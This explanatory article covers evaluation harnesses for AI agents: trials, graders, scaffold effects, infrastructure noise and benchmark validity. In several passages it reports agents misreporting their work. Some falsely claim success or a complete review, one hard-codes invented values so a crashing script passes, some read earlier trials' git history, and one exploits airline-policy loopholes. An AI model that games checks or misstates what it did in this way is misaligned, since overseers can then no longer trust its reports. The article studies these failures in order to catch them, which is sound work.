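# Evaluation harnesses for autonomous agents: measuring task completion, self-generated task success and skill-library growth

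## What an evaluation harness is and what it tracks

An evaluation harness is software that tests an AI agent. It gives the agent tasks, runs it in a controlled environment, records every step, grades the results and adds up the scores. The agent is a language model that can take actions such as searching files, running code, querying a database or sending messages. It looks at the result of each action and decides what to do next, often for long periods without human help. Developers use harnesses to find out whether a new version of an agent is better than the last one, and companies use them to decide how much work to delegate to agents.

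Consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In January 2026 NIST asked for comments on a draft guide to testing language models and agents.

Many evaluations compare several agents at one moment. A harness can also follow a single agent over months. Three measures then become interesting: how often the agent succeeds on predefined tasks written by the evaluators, how often it succeeds on tasks it set itself, and how fast its library of reusable skills grows.

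### Tasks, trials and outcomes

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the AI company Anthropic, defines the basic terms and illustrates them with an agent that books flights. A task is one test with defined inputs, a starting environment and a success criterion. For the booking agent, a task might consist of a customer's request, a copy of the airline's database from before the request, and a description of how the database should look afterwards. Each attempt at a task is a trial. An agent may pass one trial and fail another because the model's output varies from run to run, so evaluators usually run several trials of each task.

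The transcript is the full record of a trial, including every message, tool call and result. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. For example, an agent may write in its last message that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation. A grader, which can be a piece of code, another model or a person, decides whether the trial succeeded. A grader that reads only the last message can pass an agent that booked nothing.

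Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built an airline test on this principle in *τ-bench*. A language model plays the customer, and the agent talks to it and works on a mock database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. At the end, a program compares the database with the one correct final state. A second check looks for required facts, such as a refund amount, in the agent's messages. The designers conceded that passing both checks might be necessary but not sufficient. For example, an agent could process a return without first getting the customer's explicit consent, which company policy requires. The final database would still be correct, so the violation would show only in the transcript.

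Agents' claims of success often don't match the database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 9,876 trials by eight model families on τ²-bench, the successor to that test. The agents failed 393 of the 1,797 airline trials, and in 45% of those failures, or about one airline trial in ten, the closing message falsely claimed success. Across all the customer-service settings in the study, the share of failures that ended in a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview.

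The test also covers the agent scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control code that turn a model into an agent. The same model can score quite differently in two scaffolds, so a result always describes the model and scaffold together. The terms are not used consistently. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) both use "harness" for what Anthropic also calls the scaffold. The evaluation harness is separate software that tests the agent from outside.

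Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Messier*, a collection of results from 30 agent benchmarks (published sets of tasks), put these relations into a compact notation. An agent is a pair (model, scaffold). A task is a pair T = (I, s₀), where I is the instruction and s₀ the starting state of the environment. Each check vᵢ, applied to a trial, returns a result rᵢ, and a scoring rule f turns the results into a verdict:

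S = f(r₁, …, r_N), where S = 1 means success and S = 0 failure.

τ-bench scores a trial by multiplying the results of two checks, S = r₁ × r₂. If the database matches (r₁ = 1) but the agent never told the customer the refund amount (r₂ = 0), then S = 0 and the trial fails. It helps to store r₁ and r₂ as well, because S alone doesn't show which check failed.

### Why a question-and-answer test is not enough

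A question-and-answer test grades one response to one prompt against an answer key. An agent evaluation, as NIST describes it, tests whether a model can use tools in a multi-turn feedback loop to solve problems such as debugging software. Here, by contrast, each action changes the environment for the next one, so a small early mistake, such as querying the wrong customer's record, can spoil every later step. There may also be several good ways to complete the task, including some the evaluators didn't anticipate. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

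The other difficulty is that an agent's final answer is not a reliable account of the work it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five file-review jobs, including a security audit and a check of a set of mathematical proofs. All the files fit within each model's context window, and the researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results. Even by that generous standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading. Most of the misleading reports claimed a complete review, and the rest did not mention the gap, although the prompt had asked the agent to explain how it had scoped the work.

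Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. Smyth and colleagues could tell a thorough review from a partial one only because they had the agents' tool calls as well as the reports.

A sound harness therefore keeps the agent's account of its work separate from the evidence about that work. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), a study of whether agents report their progress correctly, a program checks the state of the environment at each checkpoint to determine which progress report would be true. The researchers read the model's report only after that.

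### Voyager

All three measures make sense for Voyager, an early agent that played the video game Minecraft. Players gather materials and craft them into better tools, and the game sets no final goal. In *VOYAGER*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 model in a loop to choose the agent's tasks, write the programs that carried them out and judge the results.

1. One instance of GPT-4, the curriculum, proposes a task such as mining a certain number of blocks. Its prompt lists the agent's inventory, position and surroundings and the tasks it has completed or failed so far, with instructions to look for something new that is not too hard.
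2. The system retrieves the five most relevant skills from the library. Each skill is a program, which the system finds by comparing the task at hand with a short description of what the program does.
3. A second instance writes JavaScript code for the task and may call the retrieved skills inside it.
4. The code runs in the game. The system collects error messages and the game's feedback, for example that the agent needs two more planks before it can make a stick.
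5. A third instance, the critic, looks at the task and the agent's new state and decides whether the agent succeeded. If it did not, the critic suggests a remedy.
6. After a failure the second instance rewrites the code with this feedback in view, for at most four rounds. After a success the program goes into the library. In both cases the curriculum notes the result and proposes the next task.

So no person wrote or checked the tasks, and the automatic checking limited what the agent could attempt. The critic worked from text, chiefly the inventory, and could not see the game world. The designers therefore told the curriculum to avoid building and placing tasks, which text could not confirm. Both instances still made mistakes. The curriculum sometimes called for a copper sword, which does not exist in the game, and the critic sometimes failed to recognise spider string in the inventory as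 a sign that the agent had beaten a spider.

Voyager's results were strong for 2023. In 160 rounds of prompting it discovered 63 different items, about 3.3 times as many as AutoGPT, the strongest of three competing agent designs. It made wooden tools after 6 rounds on average, compared with 92 for AutoGPT, and was the only agent to make a diamond tool, which it did in one of three runs. Wang and colleagues had to adapt the competing designs from text-based work to Minecraft themselves, and they ran each design only three times, so the finding that Voyager did better is more reliable than the exact ratios.

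The researchers also ran ablations, removing one part of the system at a time. When they replaced the curriculum with random picks from 101 items that Voyager had already shown it could obtain, the number of discoveries fell by 93%. The random order made many of these items too hard when they came up. Without the critic, discoveries fell by 73%. Without the skill library, the agent kept pace at first but levelled off later.

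In a further experiment that resembled a conventional test, the team put Voyager in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it three attempts at each of four predefined crafting tasks it had not met before. Voyager completed all 12 attempts with its skill library and 11 without it. The library mostly made the agent faster. It averaged 18 to 21 rounds per task with the library, compared with 26 to 36 without it. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own but completed 4 with Voyager's library.

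Wang and colleagues did not publish the share of self-set tasks that Voyager completed, and any such figure would have depended on the critic's judgments. *VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025), a later extension, gives some idea of how reliable those judgments were. It added screenshots so that the agent could build structures, then tested it on five predefined building tasks with ten attempts at each. The agent's own critic marked 20 of the 50 attempts as successes, but the researchers found 18 when they inspected the results by hand. Both wrongly passed attempts were pyramids, for which the critic had reported four successes instead of two.

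### What each measure is for

Success on predefined tasks is the measure that allows comparison over time. If the tasks and graders stay the same, a higher success rate in June than in January comes from a change in the agent or from luck. However, the measure covers only what those tasks test. For example, results on four crafting tasks don't show whether Voyager could have built a wall.

Success on self-generated tasks is meant to measure whether an agent can find worthwhile tasks within its ability and complete them without anyone planning them, which a fixed task list doesn't test. Because the agent chooses the tasks, its success rate also depends on how hard they are. The rate will rise if the agent proposes easier tasks, even if it has learned nothing, and may fall if it attempts harder ones, even as its abilities improve.

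Success rates on predefined and self-chosen tasks can also change in opposite directions when the terrain changes. On the predefined building tasks, by its critic's count, VoyagerVision succeeded in 13 of 25 attempts in flat worlds and 7 of 25 in ordinary hilly ones. Smyth and Suglia recorded success rates of 33% in flat worlds and 45% in ordinary ones when the agent chose its own building projects. With six runs in each kind of world, the reversal may be chance, or the agent may have chosen different projects in different terrain. Either way, one pair of rates could not have been inferred from the other.

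Growth of the skill library is supposed to show that the agent keeps what worked and builds on it instead of solving the same problems again from scratch. A count of skills is weak evidence of this by itself. Voyager added every program that satisfied its critic to the library, so the library's size was little more than a running total of self-graded successes, and a lenient critic would have inflated both numbers. The count also doesn't show whether the agent ever uses its stored skills. To test that, evaluators need to compare the same agent on the same tasks with and without its library, as Wang and colleagues did with the four crafting tasks. The difference between the two success rates is the library lift, which for Voyager was one attempt in twelve.

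### An illustrative agent

Suppose a small company has an agent that prepares its data reports. The example and its figures are invented. In a typical predefined task, the agent receives a copy of last quarter's sales records and must produce a spreadsheet of revenue by region. The grader compares the totals with figures an accountant worked out in advance. In quiet hours, the agent proposes its own jobs, such as finding duplicate entries in the customer list. When a script works, the agent saves it as a skill. The company runs its harness in the first month and again in the sixth.

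| Measure (invented figures) | Month 1 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 50 predefined tasks, 4 trials each | 60% (120 of 200 trials) | 80% (160 of 200 trials) |
| Success on self-generated tasks | 65% | 85% |
| Skills in the library | 12 | 140 |

Every number in the table has gone up, and the owner begins to wonder whether the reports could go to clients without anyone reading them first. An agent with an 80% success rate could always succeed on 40 tasks and never on the other 10, or it could fail now and then on all 50. Two measures help distinguish these cases: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. The table also doesn't show whether the graders passed the right trials, whether the agent did the work they were checking for, or whether another run of the same harness would give 80% again. Nor does it show whether the agent's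 own tasks in month 6 are as hard as those in month 1, or whether it ever opens the 128 skills it has added since month 1. Even good results on all of these points might not be enough to justify sending the reports out unread.

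## Building a harness whose runs can be repeated

In the invented company's harness, the agent's success rate on predefined tasks rose from 60% to 80% in five months. The owner can attribute that rise to the agent only if the test was the same both times. An agent works inside a computer environment, so a leftover file or a lower memory limit can change its score even if nobody has modified the agent. An unannounced change by the model's provider can also affect the score.

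### The life of a trial

Suppose the harness is about to run one trial of the company's sales-report task.

The harness first loads the task. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides every task into an instruction, an environment, tests, and a solution that shows the task can be done. The format comes from Harbor, a software library first written for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line jobs. The four parts must stay consistent with each other. If someone corrects an error in the sales records but doesn't update the accountant's totals, every correct spreadsheet will fail. Data fetched from the web can also change without anyone noticing, so for *DSAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of data-science work, the researchers downloaded all the public datasets in advance.

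Every trial also needs a new, clean environment, usually a container, which is a sealed-off file system with its own programs. In some of Anthropic's internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the git history (a record of changes to a set of files) left by earlier trials. Reusing an environment can also lower scores. If earlier trials have used up the memory, several later ones may fail for that reason alone, and the harness will count one fault as several failures of the agent.

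A skill library complicates this because its purpose is to carry skills from one task to the next. One solution is to copy the same snapshot of the library into every trial and discard whatever the agent adds during the test. Otherwise the agent has a bigger library in the last trial than in the first, and its score depends on the order of the tasks. A skill saved while solving a test task could also contain the answer, as the git history can.

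The harness then starts the agent with fixed limits on time, steps, processors and memory. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, each task has its own limits, with separate timers for the agent and the grader, according to *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026). With a single timer, a slow agent could finish the task and still fail because the grader ran out of time.

The harness logs every model call and tool call, including errors. Without that record, an infrastructure fault can look like a lack of ability. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen when model providers limit the number of requests per minute. If an agent hits the limit and neither retries nor reports the error, the harness marks its answer wrong.

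Programs an agent started may still be running in the background after its last message, so the harness needs to stop those too. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), where agents build other agents, the harness saves a snapshot of the file system and halts the agent's container before it starts the environment that holds the test cases. If that environment started first, a leftover process could reach the test cases at the network address it had already been using.

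The harness then inspects the outcome, which for the sales report means opening the spreadsheet. For a task that involves sending an email, it reads the mail server's log, as *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* recommends. The grader then judges the outcome, and a faulty grader can still produce a wrong result even if the trial has gone well up to this point.

Last, the harness destroys the environment. It has to copy out the transcript and the agent's files first, because they can't be recovered afterwards. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risky behaviour by office agents, sometimes keeps a container for debugging, but records which ones were kept and excludes them from later runs.

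### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues built their harness because evaluators kept rewriting the same harness code for each new benchmark, often with bugs. Running one benchmark's tasks in sequence could also take weeks. Published results were hard to compare because only two of the nine benchmarks the team chose had results for at least four of the team's models in the same scaffold.

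The design keeps agents and benchmarks apart. A benchmark supplies the task data, the necessary files and the scoring procedure. An agent has to supply only one function, which takes the task inputs and returns the agent's answers. The harness does everything in between:

- It creates a separate environment for each task, in a container or on a rented virtual machine. Developers can also run agents directly on their own computers, without isolation, while they are still fixing bugs.
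- It copies in the task data and the agent's code, enforces the time limits and collects the output.
- It labels every model call with the task it belongs to, so that the team can work out what each task cost.
- It scores the answers, saves the logs and deletes the machine.

Running hundreds of virtual machines at once lets an evaluation finish in hours. The team ran 21,730 trials of nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, for about $40,000. The strongest models tested were from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so the rankings are out of date, though the findings about scaffolds, costs and faults are less so.

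The choice of scaffold often changed scores substantially. On Online Mind2Web, a web-navigation benchmark, GPT-5 completed 42% of tasks in a scaffold called SeeAct and 32% in one called Browser-Use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 28% in SeeAct and 38% in Browser-Use, so testing in only one scaffold would have given the wrong ranking for the other. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, GPT-5 scored 12% in the team's general-purpose scaffold and 46% in one designed for such work. The specialised scaffold did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. The general-purpose scaffold was usually cheaper.

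Higher spending often did little to raise accuracy. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577 and scored two points lower than GPT-5 in SeeAct, which cost $171. The most expensive model gave the best accuracy for its price on only one of the nine benchmarks, while the cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash did so on seven at the low end of the price range. Setting a model to reason for longer did not raise accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Because of cost, the team skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, where they expected to spend about $20,000, and ran most combinations only once, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

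Two later studies measured the size of the scaffold effect. Shi and colleagues ran eight models in two scaffolds each on 54 benchmarks, for about 300,000 trials. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst models and 9 points between the scaffolds. The model therefore mattered about five times as much as the scaffold, but the models ranged from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and a narrower range would have made the ratio smaller. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, compared seven scaffolds with ten recent models on 274 office and software tasks. For nine of the models, the average score differed by 5 to 9.5 points between the best and worst scaffold. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65 in one scaffold and 26 in another. The share of tasks that GLM-5.3 completed in full varied by 13.5 points across scaffolds. With GPT-5.6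 Sol, one scaffold cost 2.97 times as much as another and completed fewer tasks in full.

Even nine points is a lot for a company tracking one agent. If the company replaces the scaffold between month 1 and month 6, the agent may improve, but the company can't attribute the gain to the model or the skill library.

### What the logs contained

Kapoor and colleagues also searched 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks using Docent, a tool in which a language model looks for behaviour that matches a written description. When people checked samples of the flagged trials, 87% to 100% of the flags were correct, depending on the benchmark. Nobody measured how many cases the tool missed, so its counts are better read as minimums.

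Some agents took shortcuts. On AssistantBench, which asks for facts that take a long web search to find, agents came across the correct answer in a copy of the benchmark or a paper about it in eight cases. In at least some of these, the agent noticed what it had found and carried on without using it. Other agents hard-coded plausible numbers to pass the tests. For example, when a script on CORE-Bench kept crashing, DeepSeek V3 edited the file and added invented values.

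In the airline test, other agents made mistakes that would have cost real money. Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000, and GPT-5 failed to charge $50 for an extra bag. A pass-or-fail score hides how serious a mistake is, because an agent that declines to answer gets the same zero as one that leaks a customer's credit card details.

Depending on the benchmark, 40% to 56% of failed trials contained at least one fault in the environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, compared with 2% to 28% of successful trials. Kapoor and colleagues could not replay the trials with the faults removed, so these figures don't show that the agents would otherwise have succeeded. On AssistantBench, their description of a fault also covered only trials that had ended without a final answer, which almost guaranteed a link with failure. Another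 kind of fault was a conflict between instructions. AssistantBench required agents to return a blank if they found nothing, but the scaffold required an explanation marked as unsuccessful, which the grader scored as a wrong answer.

The agents' behavior also mattered. In more than 60% of failed trials on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, the agent broke an explicit instruction. Agents that checked their work with a test or a second source were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Even strong models rarely finished a coding or science task without at least one failed tool call, but they often recovered.

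The airline test's official scaffold shows the agent a few worked examples before it starts, and the file of examples contained actual test tasks. The team had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this scaffold and had to throw out the scores. They found the leak only because they had the transcripts. The overcharged customer and the free bag come from the same discarded runs, so they show what these agents could do wrong, but not how often they would do it in a sound test.

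### The effect of memory limits

Hardware can also change a score. Anthropic ran the experiment in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) after finding that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in its computing cluster.

The cause was how the cluster enforced memory limits. Software that runs containers lets users set how much memory to reserve for each container and the limit at which to kill it. Anthropic's cluster used the benchmark's recommended amount for both, so a momentary spike was enough to end a trial. The leaderboard's provider let containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

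Engineers then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks in six configurations, from strict enforcement of the recommended resources to no resource limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under strict enforcement to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement.

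Up to about three times the recommended resources, errors fell sharply but success changed no more than chance could explain, because most of the agents that ran out of memory would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points and success rose by almost 4. The extra resources let agents use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory. In one statistics task, some models start by installing the standard Python data-science packages, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory.

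So the generous setting was partly a different test, because it favoured agents that make good use of plentiful resources, while the strict one favoured economical agents. The size of the effect depends on the tasks. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten trials each, five times the usual memory raised success by only 1.54 points. The effect had the same direction for other Anthropic models, but Anthropic did not rigorously test other developers' models. Its engineers also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly at busy hours, though they did not measure this.

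Anthropic recommends reserving a set amount of computing resources for each task and setting a separate, higher ceiling, with the two close enough that scores at each level differ by no more than chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the recommended amount was close enough. The company also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 percentage points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. A rise from 60% to 80% is well beyond the effect Anthropic found, but a rise from 77% to 80% after a move to a bigger server would be little evidence that the agent had improved.

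### What to freeze and what to record

Evaluators who want to repeat a test months later can freeze most of it, including the tasks, the scaffold and the hardware limits. The model is usually the hardest part to freeze, because another company runs it.

Providers don't always announce when they change a model. Kapoor and colleagues found that Together AI began serving a new version of DeepSeek R1 under the old name on the day the new version came out, so tests of "DeepSeek R1" from before and after that day measured different models. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, could by default send one request to a model stored at 4-bit precision and the next to an 8-bit version. Lower precision makes a model cheaper to run but can change its answers. A setting such as "high" reasoning effort also has no fixed meaning across companies. One software library set it to 4,096 tokens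 for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI did not publish its figure.

Benchmarks also change, often for good reasons. According to *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), Terminal-Bench 2.1 revised 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Sixteen had instructions that did not match their tests, eight had problems in the environment and twelve had drifted over time, with some tasks in more than one group. Z.ai had already published its own corrected edition, Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified. When an instruction and its test do not match, Z.ai rewrites the instruction to state what the test checks, which can give away part of the solution, while version 2.1 more often changes the test to accept any correct answer. Z.ai also adapted all the environments to one scaffold, Claude Code. A score on "Terminal-Bench 2" could therefore come from any of three versions of the benchmark.

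Network access is easy to overlook, but it affects how hard a task is and how likely the agent is to find the answer online. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents' memory, kept the answers off the agent's file system but could not cut off network access, because the agent needed it to reach its model. The paper therefore claims only file isolation.

Good records are precise. *ORACLE* (2026), a study of how to divide work among models, gives the scaffold as version 2.2.8, the grading software as version 5.0.2 and the time limit as 900 seconds. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that use computers and robots, also asks for random seeds, budgets and the number of trials. The company with the reporting agent could keep a record like this:

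| Part of the test | What to freeze | What to record at every run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A dated version or, better, downloaded weights | Provider, precision, reasoning setting, date and time |
| Scaffold | Code, prompts and software libraries | Version of the code and snapshot of the skill library |
| Tasks and graders | Instructions, data, container images and tests | Version number and all corrections since the last run |
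| Hardware | Processors, reserved memory, memory ceiling and time limits | Machine type, number of simultaneous trials and killed containers |
| Network | Permitted addresses and local copies of outside data | All requests to outside addresses |

### Rollout Cards

Reproducing a score requires a record of how crashed trials were counted, as well as a record of the set-up. Suppose the agent succeeds in 120 of 200 trials, and 10 of the other 80 crash because the provider's servers are down. Its success rate is 60% if the crashes count as failures and 63% if the company leaves them out. Either rule is defensible, but nobody can compare scores from two months without knowing which rule applied in each.

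Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, propose a standard for publishing this information. "Rollout" is another word for a trial. A card contains the full record of the trials, including the task, the environment, the agent's actions, the files it produced, the timing and any failures. With the record come three descriptions of how the evaluators got from it to their score:

- The view is the part of the record that the analysis uses, such as the final spreadsheet and the correct totals.
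- The reporting rule is the procedure that turns this material into a score. It covers the grader, the treatment of crashed trials and the way of averaging.
- The drops manifest lists what the analysis left out, for example the 10 crashed trials or the time each action took.

To see how common the problem was, Masters and colleagues audited 50 popular software repositories for training and testing models. None reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped trials next to the main score. Most dropped such trials without showing how many, and others counted them as ordinary failures. They also found 37 cases in which two pieces of software would give different success rates, costs or times for comparable evidence.

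The researchers then graded existing records under different rules. On SWE-bench Verified, one agent had submitted no solution for 50 of 500 problems, and a rival had submitted none for 4. The rival led by 15.6 points if missing solutions counted as failures and by 13.3 points otherwise. On τ-bench, changing the grader shifted scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The largest gap, 20.9 points, came from a set of machine-learning competitions where "passing" could mean either beating the median entrant or winning a gold medal. Those are plainly different achievements, so the τ-bench result is better evidence of a hidden problem. Scores on simple coding and science questions changed by a point or less.

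Researchers can also use saved records to answer questions that the original evaluators didn't ask. In one public test of agent safety, for example, agents gave 4,855 written responses that the graders considered safe. In 1,002 of those cases, or 21%, the agent had made a forbidden tool call.

In a long comparison, the company can therefore apply a corrected grader to the month-1 trials without running them again. Rollout Cards do not stop anyone from choosing a flattering measure. Privacy rules may prevent a company from publishing its complete records, but it can still keep them for its own use.

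### Checking the harness

A harness is software with its own bugs, so it needs tests before anyone relies on its scores. These tests don't require judging how good the agent is.

1. **Run the reference solution.** Each task should come with a known correct solution, and the harness should pass it. *SkillsBench* (2026) accepts a task only if its solution passes every time. The check has to run on the machines that will run the evaluation. When the researchers behind *Veritas* (2026) tried the official solutions to 66 Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks on their own system, 22 failed, 10 gave no verdict and one environment did not build. Only half of the tasks were usable there. The fault may lie in that system or in the tasks, but either way a perfect agent would have scored badly.
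2. **Run an agent that does nothing.** It should fail. If it passes, either the environment already contains the solution or the grader is checking too little. Some tasks need extra thought here. *Veritas* includes 24 airline tasks in which the correct solution leaves the database unchanged, as it would if the agent rightly refused a request. A check of the database alone would pass an agent that never replied to the customer.
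3. **Try to break the isolation.** In *DreamBench-SWE*, the researchers planted a file outside the agent's container and confirmed that the agent could not read it. If isolation is unavailable, the harness records an error instead of running the agent without it.
4. **Look into tasks that no agent passes.** With strong models, a success rate of zero over many trials usually points to a broken task, according to Anthropic. Shi and colleagues examined the hardest tasks from more than 30 benchmarks and rejected about a third as broken. In four of them, the harness never triggered the simulated events that the grader was waiting for, so every trial ran out of time whatever the agent did.
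5. **Run the same agent twice.** The two scores should differ by no more than chance allows. For an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, with 50 tasks and four trials each, two runs should fall within about 10 points of each other 19 times out of 20. That figure assumes independent trials, so a server failure that hits many trials at once can produce a larger gap. It makes sense to do the second run on another day and at another hour.

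The first check is easy enough to repeat before every evaluation. *ORACLE* uses a small version of it for one system, having the harness grade two known solutions before the researchers trust any batch of results. If the company moves to a new harness, it can also run the same agent in both and compare the scores, as Shi and colleagues did for the benchmarks they converted.

The fifth check is the best protection for a comparison over months. The company can keep the month-1 agent, with its original scaffold and 12 skills, and run it again in month 6 next to the current one. If the old agent scores close to 60% again, the test has probably stayed the same. If it scores 75%, most of the apparent progress came from something else, perhaps a silent update to the model or a larger server. The old agent can be rerun only while the provider still offers its model. For a second reference that no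 provider can change, the company can run an agent on its own machines, using a model with downloadable weights.

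## Deciding whether a task was completed

Judging whether a trial succeeded involves three separate questions. For the company's sales report, they are:

- Did the outcome meet the written criterion? The totals in the spreadsheet either match the accountant's figures or they don't.
- Does the criterion capture what the company wanted? If the owner wanted a report fit for a client, correct totals under the wrong regional headings won't do.
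- Was the way of getting there acceptable? An agent could produce a perfect spreadsheet after uploading the customer records to a public website that adds up columns.

Most graders answer only the question about the written criterion.

### A failed task that helped the customer

Claude Opus 4.5 failed an airline task by proposing a solution the grader didn't expect. In the version in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, a distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wants to fly two days later. The airline doesn't allow changes to such tickets, so the grader expected a refusal. The model noticed that the policy lets any passenger change cabin, and that passengers in higher cabins may change their flights. It proposed upgrading the ticket first and then moving the flights, at extra cost to the customer.

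The outcome did not meet the written criterion, so the grader applied its rule correctly. Whether the rule was right is harder to say, because that depends on what the airline wanted. If it only wanted people on the cheapest fare to pay more for flexibility, the upgrade served that purpose and the criterion was too narrow. If it wanted to prevent changes to those bookings altogether, the criterion was sound and the policy had a loophole. Anthropic has taken both views. Its launch announcement calls the solution legitimate, while its system card for the model (a technical report published with a release) describes it as a path to an outcome that the policy was meant to prevent. An airline would have more reason to object to other trials, in which the model cancelled the booking and made a new one, or considered moving the customer back to basic economy after the change.

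The model probably used the loopholes mainly because of the policy's wording. When Anthropic's testers stated explicitly that the airline wanted to prevent every route to a change, the model stopped using them. Anthropic also corrected the airline tasks, fixing the loopholes and several other faults. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had both scored about 70% on the original tasks. On the corrected ones they scored 87.8% and 77.4%, so the faults had hidden a gap of about ten points.

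An agent can leave the database in the correct state and still break rules along the way. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined successful τ-bench trials by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. They used GPT-5 to check each transcript for violations such as breaking company policy, misstating it to the customer, claiming an action that never took place or inventing a price. The share of successes with at least one violation ranged from 27% to 78% across the agents. The agents had originally passed between 18% and 58% of tasks in all four trials, but none exceeded 24% once trials with violations counted as failures. The exact shares are less certain than the general finding, because the judge was also one of the agents under test and the standard was so strict that leaving one of the customer's questions unanswered could disqualify a trial.

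### Task validity and outcome validity

A passing grade is supposed to show that an agent has some ability. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, split that inference into two steps:

ability ⇔ completed task ⇔ passing grade

An evaluation has task validity when an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. It has outcome validity when the grader passes every trial in which the agent completed the task and no others.

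Task validity fails if the folder with the sales records also contains the finished report, because an agent can then complete the task by copying a file. It also fails if the records for one region are missing, because then no agent can succeed. Outcome validity fails if the grader checks only the grand total, since a spreadsheet with two regions swapped will pass.

Zhu and colleagues drew up a checklist from 17 widely used benchmarks and applied it to ten of them. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in how they reported results. These flaws made some scores too high and others too low. KernelBench, where agents write code for graphics processors, tested each program on random numbers but never varied the data's shape or memory layout, which inflated success rates by about 31 percentage points. OSWorld, where agents operate a computer, relied on live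 websites. Changes to those sites broke 13 of its 46 browser tasks, which made one leading agent's score on the browser tasks 28 points too low.

On τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that did nothing scored 38%, ahead of one built on GPT-4o, because many of these tasks call for a refusal that leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues call this a failure of task validity, but in their detailed findings they also list it as a breach of outcome validity checks. Both descriptions fit, since task validity failed when the agent passed without any knowledge of ticket rules, and outcome validity failed when the grader counted silence as a refusal.

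The researchers also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites. One kind of attack makes a database pause and extracts information from the length of the delay. The grader looked for the pause command in the database log, but a command can appear there without running. This fault alone had inflated measured success by 32.5 points.

A later project, *Automating ML for Science* (2026), used the checklist to design its own evaluation. A separate agent computes each score on data the tested agent cannot access, using a standard program instead of code the tested agent wrote. The main checklist item the project could not satisfy was a comparison with human researchers.

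### Choosing a grader

Anthropic recommends grading with code wherever it is good enough, with models where the task needs more flexibility, and with people mostly to check the code and model graders.

| Grader | Strengths | Weaknesses | Use in the sales-report task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Fast, cheap and repeatable | Can reject correct work in an unexpected form | Compare regional totals with the accountant's |
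| Model | Can judge free text and unforeseen solutions | Costs more, and its verdicts can vary from run to run | Judge whether the written summary fits the figures |
| Person | Closest to an expert user's judgment | Slow and expensive, and experts can disagree | Grade a sample to check the other graders |

Checks written in code can accept wrong answers as well as reject correct ones. A program that searches an answer for "revenue rose" will also pass "it is not true that revenue rose", and one that searches for a number will pass an answer that lists every plausible number.

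An unclear task cannot be graded reliably. Anthropic's test for clarity is whether two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on a trial. It describes several tasks from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, that asked agents to reach a stated score when the grader required them to exceed it. As a result, models that followed the instructions failed and those that ignored the target did better.

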